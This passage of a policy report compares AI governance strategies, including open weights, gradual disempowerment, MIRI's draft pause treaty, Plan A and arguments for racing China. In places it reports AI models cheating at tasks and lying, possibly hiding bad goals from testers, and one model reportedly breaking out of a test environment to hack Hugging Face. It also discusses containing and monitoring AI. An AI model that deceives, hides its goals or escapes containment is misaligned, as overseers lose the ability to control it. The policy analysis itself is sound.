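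They oppose nonproliferation, which means limiting how many actors can obtain powerful AI. They think it would require unprecedented international cooperation and would fail as soon as someone leaked a model or an adversary learned to train one. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a later essay in the series, estimates that publicly available AI is at most a few months behind the frontier, which is consistent with Epoch AI's estimate of the average lag for open-weight models. If that is right, restrictions can delay access by only a few months, and governments should use that time to work on defences.

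Some of their confidence depends on AI helping defenders more than attackers in cybersecurity, as they argued in April 2025. But OpenAI restricts access to GPT-6 Cyber, so it evidently doesn't trust that advantage to hold if everyone gets the best model at once.

### Open weights as a check on power

Open weights are where the three programmes differ most in practice.

| Programme | What it would do about open weights | What it would do if AI suddenly became dangerous |
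|---|---|---|
| d/acc | Allow them, and ask more of developers who keep control of their models than of those who give it up | Cut compute for a year or two |
| Polycentric governance | Leave the decision to each regulator, unless the shared rules set a limit | Nothing specific |
| Resilience | Encourage them cautiously for now | Change course |

Publishing weights disperses power in a way that is hard to reverse. Nobody can withdraw a model that thousands of people have copied, and outsiders can study it for hidden loyalties, though they might not find them. But this permanence is also the main objection to publishing. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* warns that others can modify a published model to get round its safeguards, and that nobody can contain it. This is a particular problem for polycentric governance, because one permissive regulator would in effect decide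 for the whole world. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that open releases could make a superintelligence harder to control, so they want governments to be ready to change course, but that would come too late for any weights already in circulation.

Open weights also check power only while they stay close to the frontier. If every developer's capability doubles every six months, a small lead stays small in proportion. But if AI improves itself, each doubling may come sooner than the last. Suppose capability *x* grows at a rate of *x*², and the leader starts at 1 and a follower at 0.9. When the leader reaches 10, the follower is at 4.7, and when the leader reaches 100, the follower is at only 8.3. The formula is just an illustration, and it assumes the follower can't copy the leader. Buterin has since proposed adversarial interoperability, which would make copying easier, according to ForkLog's *Buterin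 Proposes ‘Adversarial Interoperability’ Strategy to Combat Monopolies*. The term means making products that work with a dominant company's products whether or not it agrees. Distillation is perhaps the nearest equivalent for frontier models, and American companies are trying to stop it.

### Competition and conflict

A company that wants three months to investigate a deceptive model still risks losing its place to a less careful competitor. Pluralists mostly answer that the law can change what companies compete on. If customers are liable for what their AI does, they will pay more for safe AI, even if it arrives three months later. This could work well for harms that a court can trace and a company can pay for. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that courts will always be able to tell what caused the harm, and nobody could pay for a catastrophe that killed millions. Buterin acknowledges that liability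 wouldn't restrain armies, which he thinks are the most likely to cause a disaster with superintelligence. A regulator with the power to refuse any training run would be more effective, but a pluralist who accepted one would be accepting centralised development.

More developers could also mean more actors with the means to attack each other. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* suggests that AI could help them cooperate instead. Software agents could search for agreements that benefit both sides and negotiate the terms. If their code were open, each agent could read the other's and check in advance that the other would honor the agreement. This might make business contracts much cheaper. States would be harder to convince, because a government can publish one program and run another, and nobody can yet read a large neural network's weights and predict what it will do.

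Otherwise pluralists have to rely on better defences, and they need these in every field where AI makes attack easier, since good cybersecurity won't stop an engineered virus. Defences also tend to take longer to build than attacks. Someone might design a virus in months, but putting air filters in most of the world's buildings would take years. Buterin himself thinks that decentralisation without strong defences would leave a constant risk of catastrophe, or of a self-appointed protector who takes over for good. Pluralists have no good answer if attack stays easier than defence in even one field where a single successful attack could kill most people.

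### Losing influence when nobody seizes power

Kulveit and colleagues use the term "gradual disempowerment" to describe how people could lose control of their societies without a coup, a war or any sudden leap in AI. Economies and governments serve people fairly well today partly because they need them. In the United States, labour income is about 60% of GDP and consumer spending about 70%. If AI did most of the work, people would earn less, and companies would have less reason to make what people want. A government that lived on taxes from AI profits would have less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. Governments that live on oil revenue already tend to depend less on their citizens, though Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one.

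Competition might leave people with little say over anything important, even if nobody intends it. A company that insists on human approval for its decisions loses business to one that doesn't, and governments fear falling behind rival countries in the same way. People might still end up richer than today. In a worse outcome, AI-run businesses would outbid them for land and energy until they could no longer afford to live.

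Pluralists usually rely on competition to prevent anyone from gaining too much power, but here competition takes power away from people. A single project wouldn't automatically solve the problem, because companies and governments would still compete to replace people with whatever AI it sold them. But the project could refuse to sell AI for some uses, whereas an independent developer that refused would probably lose the customer to another developer.

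Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that worsens disempowerment, and ignore the conflicts and political movements that might slow or reverse it. He is surely right that people will resist, but Kulveit and colleagues do consider why they might fail. They expect companies to spend their growing wealth on influencing politics and culture, and unions to lose their leverage once AI can do their members' jobs. Resistance would therefore have to come early, while employers and governments still needed people. Any limits it won would probably also have to bind competitors in other countries, which takes more coordination than most pluralists want.

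Narayanan and Kapoor think there will be time, because they expect people to keep control of how organisations use AI. Buterin would build AI as a tool rather than an independent agent, and eventually connect it closely to human brains so that people can keep up. But he believes slowdowns can't last in a free world, because whoever cheats the most gets ahead. By the same reasoning, a company that let its AI act alone would overtake one that waited for human decisions. Kulveit and colleagues wrote that nobody had a concrete and plausible plan to stop gradual disempowerment, and pluralists haven't produced one since.

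## The case for a verified international pause

A slower pace would give people longer to find a plan against gradual disempowerment. But the people with the most detailed plans for an international pause want it mainly because they expect superintelligence to escape human control. They believe superintelligence built in the next few years would be too dangerous, that making it safe will take longer than that, and that no company or country will stop while its rivals carry on. They conclude that rivals have to stop together, with some way to check on each other.

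### Why stop, and why together

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, wants governments to prevent superintelligence until someone knows how to control it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out the institute's reasons. Developers train a model by adjusting billions of numbers until it does well at its tasks. They don't write its goals by hand, and nobody can tell from the numbers how it will behave in situations unlike its training. Developers haven't managed to stop existing models from cheating at tasks or lying to users. Scher and colleagues expect worse problems from models so capable that people couldn't recover from a failure.

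None of this proves that a superintelligence would turn on people, but the argument doesn't need proof. Scher and colleagues think even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify stopping. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform people at every task. Those answers are guesses about something that has never happened, but a critic still needs a positive reason to think the risk is much lower. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, expect people to keep control of how organisations use AI.

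Daniel Kokotajlo, who works on AI scenarios at the nonprofit AI Futures Project, thinks superintelligence is too close for governments to wait. In *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a July 2026 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, he gives the end of 2028 as his median estimate for when AI will do all AI research. He also cites an incident from that month, when an OpenAI model used previously unknown software flaws to break out of a test environment and hack another company, Hugging Face.

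Kokotajlo expects safety research to take years because testing won't reveal every flaw. A capable model with bad goals might hide them until it no longer had to. Developers may also have to stop and start again with a different design several times on the way to superintelligence. He thinks all this will probably add more than a year, and that a decade probably wouldn't be enough if only humans did the research. AI companies hope to shorten the work by having AI do much of it. Scher and colleagues call that an irresponsible gamble, since early AGI may not be able to solve the problem quickly, or may not be trustworthy enough to be given the work.

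According to Axios, it is common even inside the industry to claim that nobody will stop alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China paused too but nobody else did, the next closest developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. But these estimates cover only the time needed to reach the present frontier, and Chinese companies would then have less American work to copy. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. A country could therefore probably begin a pause alone, but it couldn't sustain one for long unless others joined.

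### MIRI's draft agreement

Scher and colleagues drafted an agreement that they think governments should sign. The United States and China would lead it through an Executive Council, which could later admit other powers, and nearly every country would eventually join the agreement. Members could keep using existing AI, but to stop making it more capable, they would limit both the scale of training and the research that improves AI.

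The limits on training are based on the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. Members would prohibit runs above 10²⁴ operations, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so a run of that size would be prohibited. MacAskill's draft treaty starts to restrict training at 10²⁷ operations, a thousand times this upper limit. Scher and colleagues would rather set the limit too low than too high, because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous.

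Inspectors would enforce these limits by monitoring chips. Nobody could keep more computing power outside a monitored facility than 16 Nvidia H100 chips provide. Those chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip sustained 10¹⁵ operations a second, 16 of them would reach the lower threshold in about a week but would need two years to reach the upper one. Someone could therefore break the rule on medium-sized runs at home, but training anything near the prohibited size would take about two years or require a much larger illegal cluster.

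Better methods would gradually make those limits useless. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations now would take 10²² in just over four years, and anyone could then train it without permission. A single invention can also speed this up. The transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the number of operations needed by a factor of about seven, equal to around two years of ordinary progress.

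For that reason, members would also prohibit research that makes general AI more capable or inspections less reliable, with exceptions for narrow applications such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues believe governments could enforce the ban because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Officials would interview these researchers, encourage whistleblowers and use their intelligence services. Approved training runs could use only methods on a list, so an unfamiliar method would be evidence of illegal research.

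Countries that joined the pause might get security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure. Those that stayed out couldn't buy AI chips or the equipment to make them, and might face sanctions. If one of them tried to build superintelligence, members could disrupt the project.

Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their agreement doesn't exist, so they propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and adding the restrictions in stages, as governments have often done in arms control. The agreement has no end date. Members might lift the restrictions once researchers had spent years successfully solving problems in alignment (making AI pursue the goals people intend) and agreed on which methods work. Another possible condition is a globally monitored AI project that proceeds with due caution. The proposal is therefore a pause rather than a ban, though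 it could last for decades and might end in centralised development.

The draft may already be partly out of date. Scher and colleagues thought it would work if governments adopted it in late 2025, but they warned that once a model could do much of AI research itself, limits on training wouldn't be enough, and governments would also have to control how people used existing models. Anthropic's claim that Claude now leads 26% of its research suggests that models may be close to that point. An agreement signed in 2027 or later would probably need more intrusive inspections than the draft describes.

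### Plan A

In July 2026 Kokotajlo and his colleagues published a different proposal, called Plan A. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction, through a story in which the American government makes good decisions and other governments pursue their own interests. In that story, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without a deal.

In the scenario, the United States and China make their deal in 2029 and stop large training runs for about six months. They find the existing chips and move them to data centres that both sides can inspect. Scott Alexander, a blogger who did some of the writing for the scenario, reports in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the team behind it expects governments to find 98.5% of existing chips, and calculates that a covert project with the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

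In the early 2030s, companies go back to training more capable models, but only up to a capability limit that both governments raise at the same rate. Around 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts, the governments stop raising the limit. The AI then does most AI safety research. It doesn't have to be completely trustworthy, because it runs in data centres that it can't leave, and AI from other companies and countries monitors it. The governments pause at this level because these measures wouldn't contain a superintelligence. By about 2040, under this plan, the AI should be reliable enough for governments to give it control over the most dangerous decisions, such as whether to launch nuclear weapons. Development of superintelligence resumes soon afterwards, though the pause can continue if the safety problem is still unsolved.

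Kokotajlo's slowdown would still be very fast by ordinary standards. Governments would have to limit economic growth to one doubling a year, and by 2036 or 2037 only 8% of Americans would still have jobs. Everyone would receive a "citizen's dividend", which Alexander puts at $25,000 a year in 2033 and, after adjusting for deflation, $1.6 million in 2035. That would keep people comfortable, but it wouldn't restore the influence they had when employers and governments needed their work. Plan A gives people more time to deal with gradual disempowerment, but much of the problem would arise during the pause itself.

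Alexander gives several reasons not to stay paused for fifty years. Arms control agreements tend to collapse. The covert project keeps using its hidden chips to make progress. Chips and methods improve until a university could train a dangerous model, and inspectors could no longer find everyone doing so. Delay also prolongs other dangers that AI might help reduce, such as engineered pandemics. MIRI's ban on research is partly a response to improving methods, but it makes the agreement harder to keep.

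The choice between the plans depends largely on how long an agreement would last and whether AI at the level of top experts would do honest safety research. Kokotajlo is unsure about both, so the scenario includes a longer halt as an alternative, which he says might be better than Plan A. He and his colleagues give Plan A, or something like it, a 5% to 20% chance of happening. Even if it does, he sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe.

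### A pause with many developers

A pause doesn't require a single project, or even a single regulator. Under Plan A, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek would keep training their own models and selling access to them. Each government would regulate its own companies and could see what companies in other countries were doing. A slow pace and public research would let other companies and countries catch up, so nobody could use a large lead to dominate the rest. Axios' *First look* (2026) lists spreading power across more companies and countries as one of the proposal's main aims.

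| | MIRI's draft | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| New frontier models | None until members lift the restrictions | Allowed up to a ceiling, which rises until about 2035 |
| AI research | Prohibited if it makes general AI more capable | Public, though governments can agree to ban parts of it |
| Who makes the rules | A coalition led by the United States and China | Each state for its own companies, within limits they agree |
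| Who does the safety research | People, with the AI they already have | Mostly AI at the level of top human experts |
| Who develops AI afterwards | Perhaps one globally monitored project | Many companies in several countries |

Development would be pluralistic worldwide but centralised within each country, because the national regulator could stop any company there. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026), a critical review, points out that the two governments also need a way to agree, which Plan A doesn't provide. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 towards AI that keeps learning while it works. American regulators want to ban the method and Chinese regulators don't. The two presidents shout at each other and make threats until China gives in. By then each country can destroy the other's new data centres, so the reviewer doubts that either would sign without knowing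 how they would settle such arguments.

One of Plan A's authors replied that even an agreement this loose would be better than the present race, and invited suggestions for a better procedure. That is a fair answer if the alternative is no agreement at all, but it doesn't make either government more likely to sign. A body that could overrule both governments would solve the problem, but it would also turn Plan A into centralised development, and neither Washington nor Beijing seems likely to accept such a body.

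The reviewer also worries about privacy, since almost all AI would run in data centres that governments inspect. Under Plan A, services that keep no record of what users ask could together use at most the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips worldwide. The cap for services that do keep records is a million times higher. The author who replied said the plan would still work with much more private use. Scher and colleagues face a similar objection, because their agreement has governments track chips and researchers. They answer that without a halt, perhaps one to ten people would end up controlling superintelligence. Their answer is a good reason to prefer their plan to an unregulated race, but not much of a reason to prefer it to a less intrusive agreement.

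### Should AI research be public?

Plan A would require companies to publish their code, training methods and experiments, and let them keep only model weights, customers' data and a few other things private. MIRI would prohibit much of this research.

The main argument for publication is that it removes the incentive to make progress in secret. Safety researchers can currently read much of a model's reasoning because the model writes it out in words. A model that reasons in a form people can't read might perform better, so each company has a reason to build one first. If rivals could copy the method immediately, the company would make its model harder to monitor without gaining a lasting advantage. Publication would also let outside researchers check whether a company was breaking the rules or training secret loyalties into a model, and they would be harder to fool than a handful of government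 inspectors.

But publication would also help covert projects. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that researchers will probably discover a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, and that publishing it would be fatal. He wanted governments to treat AI research like sensitive work on radar and nuclear weapons. Only people with security clearance would have access, and anyone who shared results would risk prosecution. He added that sharing has driven most AI progress so far. For example, Google published the transformer, and OpenAI and Anthropic built their businesses on it.

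Kokotajlo replied that limits on what researchers may say would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI is safe, though he was open to them if governments were willing and could reduce that harm. Another participant noted that if only American and Chinese officials knew about an extremely efficient method, secrecy wouldn't stop either government from using it without the other knowing.

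Secrecy would also be hard to maintain. Plan A's guess is that about 67% of algorithmic progress would leak under its proposal. The figure falls to 47% if researchers work inside secure sites and only edited reports come out, and to 14% if researchers can't leave or communicate with anyone outside. Plan A acknowledges that these guesses don't come from security experts. Its main protection is to discourage new methods altogether, so that AI improves mostly through larger training runs, which inspectors can see.

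The Chinese discovery in their own scenario shows a gap in that protection. The whole world learns of the result before the governments ban it, so anyone running a covert project already knows it. Publication is probably the better policy as long as dangerous AI requires huge data centres. If someone finds a method that doesn't, publishing it would be an irreversible disaster. MIRI's ban makes such a discovery less likely, but only if governments can stop thousands of researchers from working on forbidden ideas, which is much harder than monitoring a data centre.

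### Calls for a slower pace

Most public calls for restraint are much less detailed. A statement from late 2025 called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and the public strongly supports it. More than 50,000 people had signed the statement when the Center for AI Safety described it in a newsletter. It calls for a pause in the sense used here, because it sets conditions for resuming, but it doesn't explain how to enforce one. Scher and colleagues wrote their draft partly to show what such a prohibition could look like.

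AI companies and their employees have asked for less. In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. The same month, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* called for the option of a coordinated pause, but having that option leaves open the hardest decision, which is when to use it.

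AI company employees launched an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" in July with 1,134 signatures, including those of chief executives and chief scientists, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. They didn't ask for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* noted. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, strongly supported the letter as a request to prepare for later coordination, and said he would go somewhat further.

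Fortune (2026) called the letter's language careful and slightly vague. The signatories didn't specify how much capability would be too much, or who would decide. This probably helped the letter attract so many signatures, since people who disagree about when to slow down can still agree to build the means of doing so. The American government could already hold back releases. Fortune reported that officials had made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and offer it in restricted tiers. But that didn't stop companies from training stronger models privately, and it had no effect on Chinese developers. Inspectors who could check training in both countries would be more useful than control over American releases.

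In September, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposing that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate their pace, and that countries eventually cooperate too. That month, the news agency ANI reported that Anthropic had committed to admit evaluators on its own, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised to match that commitment. Neither promise limits how fast a company may develop AI. Amodei's condition that democracies stay ahead of China conflicts with Plan A, which would let Chinese companies catch up.

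## The case for staying ahead instead of pausing

Amodei's condition comes from an older argument, which holds that the safest course is for the United States and its allies to reach superintelligence first. It has five premises:

1. Whoever builds superintelligence first gains a decisive strategic advantage.
2. Rivals will keep trying to build it whatever the United States does.
3. Victory for an authoritarian rival would be worse than an American one.
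4. Nobody can check a pause well enough to stop a rival from secretly breaking it.
5. A country with a large enough lead can spend some of it on safety just before superintelligence arrives.

People who accept all five can still doubt that superintelligence is safe. They think the best protection available is for someone careful to build it first, and that a pause would probably let someone less careful do so.

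### From Aschenbrenner to Amodei

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of the argument in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he warned that China could compete by building power stations faster than America and stealing American algorithms. He wanted the United States to protect its AI companies from spies and keep a lead of perhaps two years. Once it was clearly going to win, it would offer China a deal. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and China would accept safety rules and limits on dangerous technology.

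Amodei proposed something similar that October and called it an "entente strategy". A coalition of democracies would secure its own supply of chips, keep them from its adversaries and develop AI quickly. It would use AI to gain military superiority and share the benefits with a growing group of countries that supported it. Eventually, its remaining opponents would do better by joining than by competing.

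By September 2026 Amodei had changed his mind about speed, though not about who should lead. His June essay still treated cooperation mainly as an alliance of democracies, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Three months later he called for a slowdown that would eventually include authoritarian states if possible. He said that slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, when studying weak models to learn how to align strong ones was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Since then, AI had begun to speed up AI research, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet.

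Amodei still opposes a pause. In a follow-up essay from 30 November, he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

President Trump rejects even a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", as Kumari (2026) reported in *AI slow down*. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* argues more carefully that democracies already have a large lead in compute and mainly need to stop helping China catch up. Anthropic cites a forecast that Huawei's total compute will drop to 2% of Nvidia's in 2027, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*. Anthropic says Chinese developers have stayed close partly by using smuggled chips and foreign data centres. Anthropic would profit from weaker Chinese competitors,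 but Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 also puts Huawei far behind. If the forecast is right, the United States could lengthen its lead by enforcing its own rules, without developing AI any faster.

The American government hasn't always acted as this strategy requires. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a review of his forecasts, points out that Washington loosened export controls, although he had expected it to treat AI as a matter of national security.

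### Would the first superintelligence be decisive?

Aschenbrenner compares the military advantage of leading in superintelligence to the American-led coalition's advantage in the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world, but the coalition's military technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 people, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years would be just as decisive. After a rapid intelligence explosion, a few months might be enough. Tiny drones might disable a rival's nuclear weapons before it could launch them.

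The Gulf War shows what a 20-year lead can do, but not how a lead of a few months in AI would grow that large. A country with better AI would still have to manufacture its drones. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks why a small advantage in models should outweigh manufacturing, energy and alliances.

In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) add that being first may not be enough. If AI improves in many small steps, a country with AI at step 30 might dominate one at step 15, but not one at step 29. A follower could also stay close by stealing model weights. Most AI companies reach level two or three on a five-level security scale, where only level five would keep out the best-resourced states.

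A decisive advantage is possible but far from certain. The possibility alone may start a race, since few governments would ignore even a 10% chance of being permanently dominated by a rival.

### Would rivals continue regardless?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start with the prisoner's dilemma that supporters of racing usually have in mind, then change its payoffs in three stages. The table shows how much each outcome is worth to one country.

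| Outcome | Supporters' view | With the dangers of a race | With doubts about a decisive advantage | With the benefits of cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Only this country races | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the final payoffs, the countries are in an assurance game. If *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 5*p* and racing is worth 1 + 2*p*, so a country should hold back once *p* exceeds one third. But when mutual restraint is worth 3 instead of 5, racing is never worse than holding back, and it is better if the rival races. The argument for holding back therefore depends almost entirely on the increase from 3 to 5, which assumes that cooperation can work. Supporters of racing deny that it can. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against reading much into the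 numbers beyond their order, and the table is more useful for showing where the two sides disagree than for settling which is right.

They have better evidence that a full race hadn't started when they wrote. Governments were investing little in frontier AI, researchers still moved between countries, and many leading models had open weights. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* describes Chinese national programmes to put AI into factories, hospitals and schools, though China's military and security agencies want it too. This doesn't prove that Beijing will hold back later, especially if Washington tries to win outright. Even when Amodei called for a slower pace, the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, accused him of trying to preserve American hegemony and shut China out of AI governance, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest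 Test*.

Chinese companies will almost certainly keep trying to catch up. But whether the Chinese government makes an all-out effort to build superintelligence probably depends partly on what the United States does, so the premise is too strong.

Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, went further in his 2024 reply to Amodei's coalition proposal. He called the strategy a suicide race because, he argued, developers are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. In his view, if the American and Chinese governments understood this, each would stop its own companies to avoid losing power to a company's AI. They would then both have reason to stop everyone else.

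If Tegmark is right, the payoff in the table when both countries race could be below 0, and a country might do better to stay out even if its rival raced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum allow for this, because human extinction might be much worse than domination by a rival. But an uncontrolled Chinese superintelligence would kill Americans too, so a country's payoff for staying out while its rival races would also fall. Staying out would help mainly by making the rival slower or more careful.

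### Would a rival's victory be worse?

A dictator with superintelligence could police a country with robots that never disobeyed and spot disloyalty before it became rebellion. Aschenbrenner fears that this would remove almost every threat that has ended past dictatorships. An authoritarian government that won the race might rule permanently, at home and abroad.

This is a good reason to prefer a democratic winner, but a democracy might not stay one after winning. An American president or executive could use AI to seize power in the ways Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe. *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, argues that a race to superintelligence would itself threaten liberal democracy by concentrating so much power in the winning project.

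Critics also argue that the supporters' other assumptions count against trying to stay ahead. The prospect of a decisive advantage gives the losing side a reason to strike first, and a leader that hurries to prevent this is more likely to lose control of its AI. Aschenbrenner accepts much of this. He expects "tremendous" incentives for first strikes, and wants to offer China a deal partly to prevent a last-ditch attack. He should therefore expect the period just before victory to be more dangerous the more decisive that victory would be.

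It would still be better for a democracy to win than for a dictator to, but only if somebody controls the superintelligence, because otherwise it hardly matters which country built it.

### Why Aschenbrenner expects treaties to fail

In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union could agree to reduce their nuclear arsenals because each would still have thousands of weapons. If one side secretly built a few more, the other could still retaliate. A world with no nuclear weapons would be much less stable, because whoever secretly built some could threaten everyone else. Aschenbrenner thinks an AI pause would be unstable in the same way, since a covert project might need only a few months to gain an overwhelming advantage. Governments that took AI seriously enough to sign a treaty would also understand how much they could gain by breaking it.

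He shows that inspectors would have to be very good, but he doesn't show that this is impossible. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that inspectors could monitor frontier AI fairly easily as long as it needs large computing clusters. They acknowledge that few people have proposed penalties strong enough to deter a major power. They also consider threatening sabotage as a deterrent, but don't decide whether it would be worth the risk of war.

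The premise holds in a weaker form, because nobody has yet shown that inspectors could verify a pause between great powers. But staying ahead is also unproven, because no country has shown that it can protect its model weights from a state determined to steal them, or control a superintelligence if it wins the race to build one.

### Spending the lead on safety

A leader might delay for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion, or move much of its compute from improving AI to making it safe. Aschenbrenner thinks a two-year lead would leave time for this and a two-month lead would leave no margin. The present lead is about seven months, so a six-month delay would use up nearly all of it. Amodei believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but the United States doesn't have that much time. It might have somewhat more time if, as ChinaTalk expects, slowing down also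 slowed the Chinese companies that follow it.

Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, thinks making the risk very small would take many years. He would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China it was serious, and then try hard to negotiate. He would resume development only if that failed and China seemed determined to build superintelligence whatever happened, and then as slowly as possible without losing. He and Aschenbrenner would therefore both accept a race in some circumstances, but they disagree about whether to seek a deal before trying to win or after victory is assured.

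Racing to build a lead can also make the lead harder to use well. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have only half as long to study each generation of models before the next replaces it. Supporters of racing reasonably reply that safety researchers need capable models to study, and perhaps to help with the research. That favours getting useful models early, but researchers still need time to work with them. Tests that reveal a dangerous model are also of little use if competition keeps the developer from stopping.

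A country with a long lead in AI could use the time to work on safety. But the United States' lead is too short for most of the plans that depend on one, and even if it won the race, its leaders might not stop in time.

### What Plan A would do to the American lead

Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* argues that Plan A could leave the United States worse placed than before if the deal collapsed. By the plan's own figures, the US share of the world's compute falls from about 80% before the deal to 35% by 2040, while China's rises from 8% to 20%. This cuts the US lead from ten to one to less than two to one. China also catches up on methods, which Plan A makes public.

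If both countries then began to race, China could use its greater industrial capacity to pull ahead. Forethought's author thinks a decisive Chinese advantage would probably lead to a single global dictator. Plan A's threat to destroy the data centres of a country that cheats would only partly help. If each side destroyed the other's, their stored chips would restore the old ten-to-one ratio, but China would keep the published methods and probably the latest chip technology.

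Even so, the author calls the objection "far from decisive", because he thinks Plan A reduces the risk of AI takeover much more than it raises the risk of Chinese domination. If the plan cut the chance of a takeover by 20 percentage points, and Chinese domination would be exactly as bad as a takeover, the plan would be worthwhile unless it raised the chance of Chinese domination by more than 20 points. Someone who thinks AI is fairly easy to control, or expects the deal to collapse, could reasonably reach the opposite conclusion.

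The United States could seek a treaty that preserves its advantage. Forethought's paper leans towards freezing the growth of compute and letting software improve slowly. It does so for other reasons, but this approach would also keep the balance of chips closer to today's. However, near parity is a large part of what Plan A offers China, which would have much less reason to sign a treaty that made a ten-to-one disadvantage permanent.

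### The cost of delay

Others oppose a long pause because people will die waiting for the benefits of AI. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years.

Bostrom develops this argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone now alive will eventually die without it. In his simplest model, people have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence ended ageing and kept their risk of death as low as a healthy young adult's, they could expect to live about 1,400 years. On life expectancy alone, they should accept up to a 97% chance that it kills everyone, because a 3% chance of 1,400 years averages out to 42 years, slightly more than the 40 they have now.

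That figure depends on strong assumptions. Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive today, so he leaves out the loss of all future generations if humanity goes extinct. He also assumes that superintelligence would greatly extend life and that ordinary medicine wouldn't do so in time. His *Astronomical Waste* (2003) used a utilitarian view that does count future people, and concluded that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

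The 97% figure also comes from comparing superintelligence now with no superintelligence ever, whereas supporters of a pause mostly want to build it later. Roughly 0.75% of the world's population dies each year. So even counting only people alive today, a one-year delay is worthwhile in this simple model if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by about 0.75 percentage points. If Amodei is right about what a year or two of safety research could achieve, a delay of that length would easily be worthwhile. A fifty-year pause would be much harder to justify, because most people alive today would die before it ended.

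Bostrom's more detailed models account for safety progress and for the quality of people's lives. In many of them, the best course is to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before full deployment. By then, rivals would be close to AGI too, so the leader could safely pause only if it was far enough ahead or its rivals had agreed to pause as well.

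## How the number of developers changes the risks

A country's lead depends partly on how many projects share its chips and researchers. In their Forethought note, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson compare one project with several, risk by risk, and tentatively oppose merging the Western projects. They count it as a merger if all the projects combine or if every project except the leader is shut down. They don't count a regulator that can refuse large training runs, because it wouldn't give any one project sole control of the technology. This report's definition of centralised development includes such a regulator, so their preference for several projects is compatible with a good deal of central control.

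### Racing at home and with China

A merger would end the race between American companies, though teams inside the project might still compete. It would also end some useful competition, because companies that want to seem more responsible than their rivals have a reason to publish safety research and look for faults in each other's models. They may also build safer products, if customers can tell the difference.

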